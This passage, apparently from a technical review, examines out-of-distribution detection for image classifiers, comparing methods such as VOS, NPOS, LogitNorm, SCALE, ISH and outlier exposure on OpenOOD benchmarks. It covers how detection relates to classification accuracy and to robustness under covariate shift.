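An early version of this training paired the classifier with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produced images near the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues ran its public code with one setting for all test sets, whereas its creators had tuned it separately for each. Average AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Further training on real outliers raised these figures to 97.2% and 77.9%.

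Later methods create outliers in feature space, which is easier than generating realistic images. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples from its low-density edge. NPOS works without assuming a particular distribution, by finding training examples that are unusually far from their neighbours and sampling new points around them.

VOS uses energy as its score, so it is compared here with an ordinary network that also uses energy. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, VOS changes near-OOD AUROC by no more than 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200. Far-OOD AUROC rises by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet-200, but falls by 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The lack of any near-OOD gain is surprising, because VOS builds its outliers right next to the known classes.

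NPOS has a larger effect and also helps on the far sets. On ImageNet-200 it scores 94.49% on the far sets, higher than any post-hoc detector on the ordinary network, but only 79.40% on the near sets. That is 4.4 points above MSP on the far sets and 3.9 points below it on the near sets.

The synthetic outliers may not be responsible for all of this, because NPOS also replaces the usual classification loss with one that shapes the features directly. CIDER is a fairer comparison, because it trains features in a similar way without outliers. On ImageNet-200, NPOS scores 3.8 points higher than CIDER on the far sets and 1.2 points lower on the near sets, though the 1.2-point gap is smaller than CIDER's variation between runs. On the near sets of CIFAR-100, NPOS scores 5.3 points higher than CIDER but 1.9 points lower than MSP.

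Other methods start from real sample outliers and make them more varied or more difficult. Wang, Vaze and Han describe two. DAL trains on the worst outliers it can find within a set distance of the sample ones, and DOE alters the network's features to simulate new kinds of outlier. Both should help if the test outliers lie just beyond the sample ones, but they should help less if the sample outliers are landscapes and the test outliers are unfamiliar birds.

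## How are detection and classification accuracy related?

Training a network to detect outliers can lower its ID accuracy. The drop is usually small when the training uses no outliers, although a few methods lower accuracy a lot. Whether a more accurate network also detects outliers better depends on how it became more accurate and on which detector is applied to its outputs.

### What does training for detection cost?

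OpenOOD v1.5 includes ten methods that change training but use no sample outliers. Zhang and colleagues report ID accuracy, in percent, for eight of them. A dash means no result.

| Method | What it adds to training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 95.06 | 77.25 | 86.37 | 76.18 |
| RotPred | a rotation task | 95.35 | 76.03 | 86.37 | 76.55 |
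| LogitNorm | logits of fixed length | 94.30 | 76.34 | 86.04 | 76.45 |
| VOS | synthetic outliers | 94.31 | 77.20 | 86.23 | – |
| ConfBranch | a separate confidence output | 94.88 | 76.59 | 85.92 | 75.63 |
| MOS | groups of similar classes | 94.83 | 76.98 | 85.60 | 72.81 |
| G-ODIN | a learned temperature | 94.70 | 74.46 | 84.56 | 74.85 |
| ARPL | a point for "not this class" | 93.66 | 70.70 | 83.95 | 75.87 |
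| CSI | contrastive learning | 91.16 | 61.60 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues describe the typical loss as less than one point. Of the 29 results, 15 are losses that small, 10 are larger losses, three are gains and one is a tie.

To predict how far a photograph of a dog has been rotated, RotPred's network has to learn where the head and legs belong, which the class labels alone may not require. But the rotation task and classification share the same features, so learning about orientation may leave less capacity for separating similar classes. This may be why accuracy falls by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. The gain of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is better read as no loss than as an improvement.

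LogitNorm changes the classification loss. Ordinary training can lower the loss on an image it already classifies correctly by making all the logits larger. With three classes, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a loss of 0.24, and doubling them cuts it to 0.04 without changing the answer. Networks trained this way tend to produce long logit vectors for outliers too. LogitNorm divides the logits by their length ‖f‖ and a temperature τ before computing the loss:

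L = −log [ exp(f_y / τ‖f‖) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / τ‖f‖) ]

Doubling the logits no longer changes the loss, so the network can reduce it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. How much this limits the network depends on τ. For K classes and a logit vector of length one, the largest possible gap between the correct logit and the others, if the others are equal, is √(K/(K−1)), or about 1.005 for a hundred classes. At τ = 1, the correct class could therefore get a probability of at most 2.7%, and training would keep adjusting the network on images it had already learned. At τ = 0.04, the gap is 25 times larger, so the maximum probability is almost 100%.

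CSI uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of one photograph similar features and to give different photographs different features. CSI also treats a rotated copy as a different photograph, so the network learns to give it different features from the original. That should make the features sensitive to anything unusual, but learning to distinguish a dog from the same dog upside down doesn't help the network distinguish dogs from wolves. On CIFAR-100, classification accuracy falls by 15.7 points. This drop may partly reflect how the benchmark trained CSI, so it is weak evidence about contrastive learning in general.

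Some methods gain more in detection than they lose in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm loses 0.8 points of accuracy, but its AUROC is higher than that of MSP on an ordinary network by 4.3 points on the near sets and 6.0 on the far sets. On CIFAR-100, G-ODIN loses 2.8 points of accuracy and gains 7.9 points of far-OOD AUROC. CSI loses a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and still does worse than MSP on the far sets, with an AUROC of 66.31% compared with 77.76%. ARPL loses accuracy on ImageNet-200 and does worse than MSP on both the near and far sets.

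Even some post-hoc detectors can reduce classification accuracy. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report ImageNet-1K accuracies of 75.58% with ReAct and 75.51% with ASH, compared with 76.18% for the same network without them. Zhang and colleagues list 76.18% for all three. The figures differ because the class labels come from different logits. ReAct and ASH alter the features, which sometimes changes the predicted class. A system can avoid the loss by taking the label from the original logits and using the altered ones only for detection.

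### Evidence that better classifiers detect better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case that accuracy and detection improve together in *Open-Set Recognition*. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while flagging new ones, so it closely resembles near-OOD detection. They used three methods to train a small network on some classes of a dataset and tested it on the rest. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network learned six classes and had to flag the other four. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

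Some of that correlation probably comes from the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from unfamiliar digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling the two therefore produces a correlation even if all the classifiers are equally good for their task. The ImageNet experiment is more informative because every network learned the same thousand classes. Vaze and colleagues tested several families of network on 1,000 new classes that resembled the known ones (hard) and 1,000 that did not (easy). The correlation was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00.

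Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is correct on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual training loss would produce perfect calibration with unlimited data, so they expect a network with a lower test error to be better calibrated. Low confidence should then be a more reliable sign that an image belongs to a new class. This last step is weak because calibration concerns images of known classes, and a network can be perfectly calibrated on those while being very confident about an outlier.

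The correlation was still useful in practice. Vaze and colleagues improved their baseline classifier with longer training, stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing, and scored images by the largest logit. This simple detector beat the published state of the art on four of six small benchmarks. When they made the same improvements to the best earlier method, it was hardly better than the improved baseline.

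In 2023, Galil and colleagues reported a positive correlation between detection performance and classification accuracy across a wide range of pretrained networks, using MSP as the detection method. Wang, Vaze and Han later reported a negative correlation on large benchmarks in their work on outlier exposure. In these studies, the architecture, network size or use of sample outliers varied along with accuracy, so it is hard to tell what produced the correlations.

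### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed several of these complications by comparing 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50. All were trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes, none of which aimed at detection. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network and retuned the adjustable ones on validation data for each, so that an ordinary network would not be favoured by settings chosen for it.

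The eight test sets were the five from OpenOOD, MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a collection of synthetic images. Besides the near and far categories, Krumpl and colleagues used "extreme" for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a fourth category for the synthetic images.

Detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50, which had 76.19% accuracy, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together, was 0.38 up to that point, −0.082 beyond it and 0.04 over all the networks. FPR95, which is lower when detection is better, fell and then rose.

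Most of the networks in the rising part had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Training against stronger attacks lowers accuracy on ordinary images and brings the logits closer together. The rise is therefore mainly evidence of how adversarial training harms both detection and classification, and it may not apply to networks that are inaccurate for other reasons.

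The correlation of −0.082 understates the later decline for some networks. It seems to pool every combination of network, detector and outlier category, and much of the variation in such a pool is unrelated to the network. Averaging over detectors and test sets first gives a clearer picture: across the 26 networks that are more accurate than the original, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about −0.54. This still doesn't establish a general rule about accuracy, because all nine networks above 79% use recipes from two software libraries, timm and TorchVision, which share many training tricks.

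| How the ResNet-50 was trained | ID accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Photographs repainted in other styles | 60.22 | 84.65 |
| Adversarial code with the attack switched off | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| timm recipe A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| timm recipe A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
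| TorchVision's second recipe | 80.92 | 74.33 |

A network's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. MixUp and AugMix produce nearly the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by more than five points. The average AUROCs of the two timm recipes differ by nine points. The network trained on repainted photographs is 20 points less accurate than the one trained with TorchVision's second recipe, but its average AUROC is 10 points higher.

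Calibration error was not a much better predictor of AUROC. The correlation between them was −0.17, and it came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

### Why some accurate networks detect badly

MixUp trains on blends of two photographs, so an equal blend of a cat and a truck has a target of 50% for each. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another and splits the label between their classes by area. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the target for the correct class falls from 100% to 91%.

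*Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) argues that such methods often harm detection because they lower confidence on ID images but not on outliers. For example, smoothing may lower confidence on ID images from 99% to 91% while confidence on an outlier stays at 90%. This seems plausible for MSP, but Vaze and colleagues improved detection with a combination of changes that included label smoothing. Because they combined it with several other changes, its own effect is unclear.

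Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four of the networks. From the original network to those trained with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision's second recipe, the features became steadily more compressed, with less variance and shorter vectors. TorchVision's recipe, which includes both MixUp and CutMix, also produced more than a hundred times as many near-zero activations. With iNaturalist as the outliers, the FPR95 of the largest logit rose from 30.6% to 57.7%, 70.9% and 77.5%, in the same order. ReAct's FPR95 rose more, from 16.8% to 40.5%, 58.5% and 88.6%. ReAct's clipping relies on a pattern of large activations that the newer recipes change, which probably also explains why it failed on Müller and Hein's ResNet-50.

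The decline beyond the original accuracy was pronounced for ReAct and for SCALE, a relative of ASH described below. It was negligible for GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers with those seen in training, and absent for KLM, which compares an image's class probabilities with typical ones. An analysis of variance gives an idea of how much these pairings matter. It divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources (% of the total):

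| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Category of outlier | 34.2 |
| Particular pairing of network and detector | 21.1 |
| Network alone | 9.7 |
| Detector alone | 7.1 |
| Other pairings and three-way combinations | 17.4 |
| Unexplained | 10.6 |

The pairing of network and detector accounts for more of the variation in results than the network and the detector do separately. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, where most detectors do poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third. The choice of training recipe made the most difference on the extreme and synthetic images, which one would expect to be the easiest.

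### Do detectors just find the classifier's mistakes?

A positive correlation could arise even if more accurate networks were no better at recognising outliers. Misclassified ID images often have low confidence, so their MSP scores resemble those of outliers, and a more accurate network misclassifies fewer images. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by computing AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. The table gives averages over the 56 networks, and its last column shows how well each score separates correct from incorrect classifications, with no outliers involved.

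| Detector | Correct ID images against outliers | Incorrect ID images against outliers | Correct against incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the overall figure is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. If a is the accuracy,

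AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect)

With the MSP figures held fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% increases the overall AUROC from 83.8% to 86.1%, even though the network separates neither group from outliers any better. The same change adds half a point for nearest-neighbour distance and nothing for GRAM. Studies that use only MSP, as Galil and colleagues mostly did, should therefore be more likely to find a positive correlation than studies of other detectors.

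This is only part of the explanation. AUROC also rose and then fell as accuracy increased when measured separately on correctly and incorrectly classified images, and the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87. On the original ResNet-50, every detector separated misclassified images from outliers better than chance. The detectors do find outliers as well as mistakes, although confidence scores separate the two much less well than feature scores do.

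### Specialists and stable detectors

SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, even though it declined on the accurate ones. Krumpl and colleagues describe SCALE and ReAct as specialists that do very well on ordinary networks but can be mediocre on others. ASH, DICE and GradNorm were also at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test new detectors.

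Other detectors were more stable. GRAM's average rank was 6.54. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the original network, and the drop for fDBD, which measures the distance to the decision boundary, was 2.2 points. GRAM's success is surprising because Zhang and colleagues, using ImageNet-1K, found an AUROC of only 61.70% on near sets and 79.71% on far sets. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the original method more closely and reads the intermediate layers, which suggests that the earlier figures are too low.

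They recommend the leading benchmark methods for an ordinarily trained network, and stable ones such as GRAM, relative Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance for a network trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation. That seems sensible for anyone who can't test several detectors. Someone who can test several has less reason to worry about the average decline, because it includes many poor pairings of network and detector that nobody would choose.

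The study is compatible with the near-perfect correlation that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets, because those ResNets differ mainly in size, while the study's 56 networks are all the same size. Making a network larger may improve both classification and detection, even if some training tricks improve only classification. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers and again found that higher accuracy did not bring better detection, but four networks are too few for a firm conclusion.

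### Augmentation that improves everything

Some combinations raise accuracy and also improve detection of both near and far outliers. The best example in OpenOOD v1.5 is AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image. With ASH, it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.16% on ImageNet-1K, the highest that Zhang and colleagues had seen. They compared six kinds of augmentation with ordinary training on the same architecture. Each cell in the last two columns gives near-OOD, then far-OOD AUROC (%).

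| Training | ID accuracy | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.18 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 / 85.27 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
| DeepAugment | 76.77 | 76.67 / 86.26 | 79.14 / 93.90 |
| RegMixup | 76.68 | 77.04 / 86.31 | 78.45 / 95.35 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78 / 85.73 | 78.21 / 94.90 |

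With MSP, five of the six augmentation methods improve accuracy and both near-OOD and far-OOD detection. With ASH, only AugMix improves all three. The other five improve near-OOD detection but worsen far-OOD detection, by as much as 3.6 points for PixMix. Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes a network rely less on incidental patterns, such as fine textures, that outliers may share. This would explain the gains with MSP, but not the far-OOD losses with ASH.

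Whether RegMixup improves detection on ImageNet-200 depends on the detector. It raises classification accuracy by 0.9 points, and with MSP it also raises AUROC by 0.8 points on the near sets and 0.7 on the far ones. With ASH, the same networks' AUROC falls by 3.0 points on the near sets and 1.2 on the far ones.

Xu and colleagues also list more training for the AugMix network, at 180 epochs (passes through the training data), than for the ordinary one, at 90. A fair comparison would need an ordinary network trained for 180 epochs. AugMix's gains were smaller on ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues trained the networks themselves. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, and detection with ASH improved by 0.5 points on near test sets and 0.8 points on far ones.

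### SCALE and ISH

Xu and colleagues took ASH apart and found that removing the small activations harmed detection, while enlarging the others helped. Their own detector, SCALE, therefore keeps every activation and multiplies them all by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest activations)

Xu and colleagues count activations above the 85th percentile as the largest, a threshold they chose using validation data. Suppose an ID image has activations of 4, 3, 3 and 2, an outlier has 6, 1, 1 and 0, and only the largest activation of each counts in the denominator. Then r is 12/4 = 3 for the ID image and 8/6 = 1.33 for the outlier, so the factors are about 20 and 3.8, and the ID image's energy score grows much more. Multiplying all the features by one number hardly affects which logit is largest, and accuracy stays at 76.18%.

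On the ResNet-50 of OpenOOD v1.5, SCALE reaches an AUROC of 81.36% on the near sets and 96.53% on the far sets. Its average over the five test sets is about 90.5%, roughly two points higher than ASH and the best version of FOLD.

Intermediate tensor shaping (ISH) applies the same idea during training. It trains an existing network for ten more epochs and changes only how the final layer is updated, weighting each image's features by its factor exp(r). Images that look most typical of the training data therefore have the most influence. The network still computes its outputs as usual, so any post-hoc detector can use them.

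Xu and colleagues include the most important control, an ordinary network trained for the same ten extra epochs. All the networks below use SCALE as the detector.

| Training | Epochs | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90 | 81.36 | 96.53 | 76.13 |
| Ordinary training, continued | 100 | 82.67 | 96.24 | 76.84 |
| ISH | 100 | 84.01 | 96.79 | 76.74 |
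| RegMixup | 120 | 80.85 | 95.94 | 76.88 |
| AugMix | 180 | 83.55 | 95.99 | 77.64 |

Compared with the original network, ISH gains 2.7 points on the near sets, 0.3 on the far sets and 0.6 in accuracy. Compared with the control, it gains 1.3 points on the near sets and 0.6 on the far sets but loses 0.1 in accuracy, so it no longer improves all three measures. AugMix doesn't improve all three either, because with SCALE it does half a point worse than the original network on the far sets. About half of ISH's near-OOD gain over the original network, and all of its accuracy gain, came from training for longer.

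Compared with the control, LogitNorm probably lowers accuracy slightly on ImageNet-1K too, despite its small reported gain. The LogitNorm network reached 76.45% with 30 extra epochs, less than ordinary training achieved with ten.

A later test of ISH was less favourable. *AdaSCALE* (2025), which proposes a successor to SCALE, reports near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 76.41% and 95.62% for SCALE on a ResNet-50 trained with ISH. The near-OOD figure is 7.6 points below the original. The two papers may have used different test sets, so the lower figure is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gain, not a failed replication.

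### Keeping features that classification doesn't need

Teacher-guided training is meant for networks that learn from only one kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that ordinary training on such data removes the features that would show that an image is of a different kind. If every training image is a tissue sample, for example, the features that all tissue samples share do not help the network choose between classes.

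They measure the loss by effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ). Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, and a 90% to 10% split gives 1.4. In six of their eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, although the features had 2,048 dimensions.

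If nearly all the variation lies in the directions that separate classes, a distance score can detect only outliers that differ from the ID data in those directions. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for nearest-neighbour distance. The typical difference between ID and OOD scores is at most ε + 4τ², where ε measures how much the two groups differ in the class directions and τ² is the remaining variation. When both are small, the scores must be similar. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose. In 38 of 40 tests, outliers did vary more than ID images outside the class directions, so some information remained there, though it was weak.

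Starting from better features did not prevent the problem. When a broadly pretrained network was fine-tuned on one of these datasets, effective rank fell during training and FPR95 tended to rise, so ordinary classification training made detection worse in the same network.

Their remedy uses DINOv2 as a teacher. They take DINOv2's features, remove the directions that separate the classes, and train the smaller network to predict what remains, alongside its usual classification task. After training, they discard the teacher and the extra output. On one dataset of tissue images, the effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1.

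On ResNet-50, FPR95 on outliers from other domains fell by an average of 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for nearest-neighbour distance across the eight datasets. Detection of unfamiliar classes within the same domain, such as a new tissue type, stayed level or improved slightly, and so did classification accuracy.

The baseline was the same architecture trained on the same labelled images without a teacher. The teacher, DINOv2, had learned from a wide range of other photographs, so the gains reflect outside data as well as the training method. By itself, DINOv2 accepted only 1.09% of outliers from other domains but 81.21% of those from unfamiliar classes within the domain. A stricter test would compare the trained network with an ordinary classifier that uses DINOv2 only to catch images from other domains, though this alternative would require running two networks.

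## Does better detection harm performance on familiar objects in changed conditions?

Better detection often harms performance on familiar objects in changed conditions. Most detectors score familiar objects in blurred, noisy or redrawn images as likely outliers, so they reject some correct answers. Training on sample outliers can also make the classifier itself less accurate on such images, even when its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changes. Some newer training methods avoid much of this drop in accuracy, though mostly in tests with small images and easy outliers.

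Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 blurred photographs of dogs and labels 800 of them "dog". A detector then flags 300 of the photographs, including 200 that were labeled correctly. Only 600 correct answers reach the user without a flag, because the classifier mislabeled 200 photographs and the detector rejected 200 correct answers. A post-hoc detector can reduce this number only by rejecting correct answers, whereas retraining a network for detection can also make it mislabel more photographs.

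### The full-spectrum test

In OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum test, a good detector accepts a familiar object, such as a dog, even when the image is blurred. The test adds three collections to the ordinary ID test images and keeps the same outliers. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. OpenOOD v1.5 uses 10,000 of these images, drawn evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

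On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of MSP falls between the standard test and the full-spectrum test, from 76.02% to 60.79% on the near sets and from 85.23% to 72.32% on the far sets. Most detectors lose more than 10 points on the near sets. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups of similar ones, drops least, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It is therefore three points worse than MSP in the standard test but five points better in the full-spectrum test. MOS may drop less because a blurred dog still clearly belongs in the animal group, even if its breed is uncertain.

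These averages understate the problem, because nearly half of the ID images are still ordinary photographs. The standard test has 45,000 of them, and the three collections add about 50,000 images. If A is MSP's near-OOD AUROC on the added images alone, then

60.79 = 0.47 × 76.02 + 0.53 × A

so A is about 47%. In other words, MSP ranks an altered picture of a known class as more foreign than a near outlier slightly more than half the time. The same calculation for accuracy, which falls from 76.18% to 54.35%, suggests that the network labels only about 35% of the added images correctly. Many of the flags therefore land on images that the network would have got wrong anyway.

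Augmentation also helps in the full-spectrum test, mainly on the near-OOD sets. The table lists AUROC (%) for near-OOD sets first, then far-OOD sets. GradNorm scores an input by the size of a gradient, and SHE compares the input's features with a stored average for the predicted class.

| Training | MSP | GradNorm | SHE | Accuracy on all ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.79 / 72.32 | 62.70 / 83.49 | 61.21 / 83.04 | 54.35 |
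| AugMix | 63.14 / 74.62 | 67.10 / 81.29 | 69.66 / 83.06 | 57.46 |
| DeepAugment | 63.51 / 75.40 | 65.66 / 76.27 | 68.27 / 78.85 | 57.82 |
| PixMix | 62.51 / 73.47 | 61.07 / 70.00 | 65.02 / 77.03 | 57.27 |

AugMix with SHE has the best near-OOD result, 69.66%, and does not lower SHE's score on the far sets. The other five augmentation methods that Zhang and colleagues tried also improve SHE on the near sets but worsen it on the far sets. With GradNorm, all six methods lower the far-OOD score.

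The more recent *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors that alter a network's activations, such as ReAct and ASH. In its full-spectrum tests on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, a version of ASH did best and the others were roughly level. The paper also measured whether altering the activations changes the labels the network gives to corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Average accuracy stayed the same. One version of the paper's own method improved accuracy a lot on some corruptions, such as contrast changes, but did worse on others.

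### Do detectors respond to new classes or to a new look?

A full-spectrum score does not distinguish between trouble finding new classes and overreaction to a change of style. To separate these problems, *ImageNet-OOD* introduces a test set of images from new classes that look as much like ordinary ImageNet photographs as possible. Its 31,807 images come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

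The researchers spent most of their effort removing ambiguous classes. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes the known class "ice cream". They also excluded all living things, because the labels in that part of the hierarchy overlap inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours picking 637 classes by hand, to avoid pairs such as violin and viola that people can hardly tell apart in a photograph. The result is a clean test of semantic shift, but it leaves out the unfamiliar animals that often make near-OOD detection hard.

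They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Each column below gives the average AUROC (%) for separating one group of known-class images from images of new classes. The new-class images are OpenImage-O photographs in the first column and come from the new test set in the others.

| Detector | Ordinary photos, OpenImage-O | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
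| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM and ASH beat MSP by 4.3 and 5.5 points. Their advantage disappears on the new test set, where none of the nine detectors beats MSP by as much as one point. This suggests that their advantage on OpenImage-O came partly from detecting a difference in how the two collections look.

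Every detector is below 50% in the ImageNet-R and sketch columns, so even MSP tends to give a drawing of a known object a higher out-of-distribution score than a photograph of an unknown one, and the newer detectors are worse. Energy and ViM are the fairest to compare with MSP because they equal it on ordinary photographs, and they trail it by 9 and 12 points on ImageNet-R. The low figures for nearest-neighbour distance are weaker evidence of sensitivity to style, since it also does badly on ordinary photographs.

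Drawings might differ more from the training data than the new classes do, so the researchers used a separately trained network to measure each image's distance from its closest ImageNet-1K image, and compared groups of images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected ImageNet-R images more readily than new classes. The researchers also enlarged a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it as more familiar than 95% of the new-class images. With ViM and ReAct, enlarging the photograph lowered that share from over 99% to about 61%. This is only one example, but it shows that a change that hardly affects the classifier can strongly affect a detector.

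A network with random weights has not learned from any ID data, so a detector that uses it should score about 50% on every test set. The detectors did score about 50% on images of new classes, but surprisingly, they flagged blurred photographs as OOD and rated noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Blur and noise evidently change the size of a network's activations even before training.

The usual full-spectrum test is also somewhat unfair. It adds drawings of known classes but no drawings of unknown ones, so any response to style counts against the detector. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes ImageNet-FS-X, which splits the classes of each altered collection into known and unknown. A detector then has to distinguish drawings of known objects from drawings of unknown ones, and style no longer indicates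 whether an object is known.

### Outlier exposure can damage the classifier

Unlike the methods discussed so far, outlier exposure (OE) retrains the network to be uncertain on sample outliers. Li and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, averaging over three training runs. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test set, and from STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections of images of the same kinds of object.

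The source of the images may explain some of this loss. The sample outliers were shrunken ImageNet photographs, and STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet. The network may have learned to be uncertain about anything that looks like an ImageNet picture, including ImageNet pictures of dogs. That would not explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are altered CIFAR photographs.

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured the same trade-off for a wider range of methods. They compared accuracy on clean ID test images with accuracy on the same images after adding Gaussian noise. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with shrunken ImageNet photographs as sample outliers. WOODS, SCONE and DUL are explained below.

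| Training | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, noisy (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| OE | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Energy version of OE | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| WOODS | 96.01 | 80.14 | 7.12 |
| SCONE | 95.96 | 78.80 | 7.02 |
| DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |

OE loses less than 0.1 points of accuracy on clean images but almost 15 on noisy ones, so checking only ID accuracy would miss this damage. The loss on noisy images depends on the choice of sample outliers. With the 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD uses, it was about seven points, leaving OE's accuracy at 80.51%.

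The loss of accuracy also depends on the weight λ given to the outlier term in training, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied in a separate experiment. With OE, a weight of 0.0005 cut FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. A weight a thousand times larger cut FPR95 only a little further, to 5.60%, but raised the error to 18.53%. With the energy version, the smallest weight improved FPR95 by about six points without reducing accuracy. Much of the harm therefore comes with the last few points of improvement in FPR95.

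### Why the two aims conflict

The explanation in *The Best of Both Worlds* is that a network cannot easily become uncertain about outliers without becoming uncertain about altered images as well. The paper states this as a lower bound on the classification loss for covariate-shifted images:

loss on altered images ≥ C − √2 · √( E_outlier[L_OE] − log K ) − 2d

Here L_OE is the outlier term of the OE loss, K is the number of classes, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the family of networks. The smallest possible value of L_OE is log K. As training lowers L_OE, less is subtracted from C, and the lowest possible loss on altered images rises.

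For a ten-class network, log K is 2.30. If the network is 90% confident about every outlier and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, L_OE is 4.06 and the bound subtracts 1.87 from C. At 50% confidence the bound subtracts 0.86, and at 10%, the aim of OE, it subtracts nothing.

The last term, d, depends on how much two classifiers disagree, measured as the average difference between their predicted probabilities. It is the largest amount by which any two classifiers in the family can disagree more on altered images than on outliers. After OE, the trained network nearly agrees on outliers with a classifier that always gives every class the same probability. If d is small, the two must also nearly agree on altered images, so the network can no longer be confident that a noisy image of a dog shows a dog.

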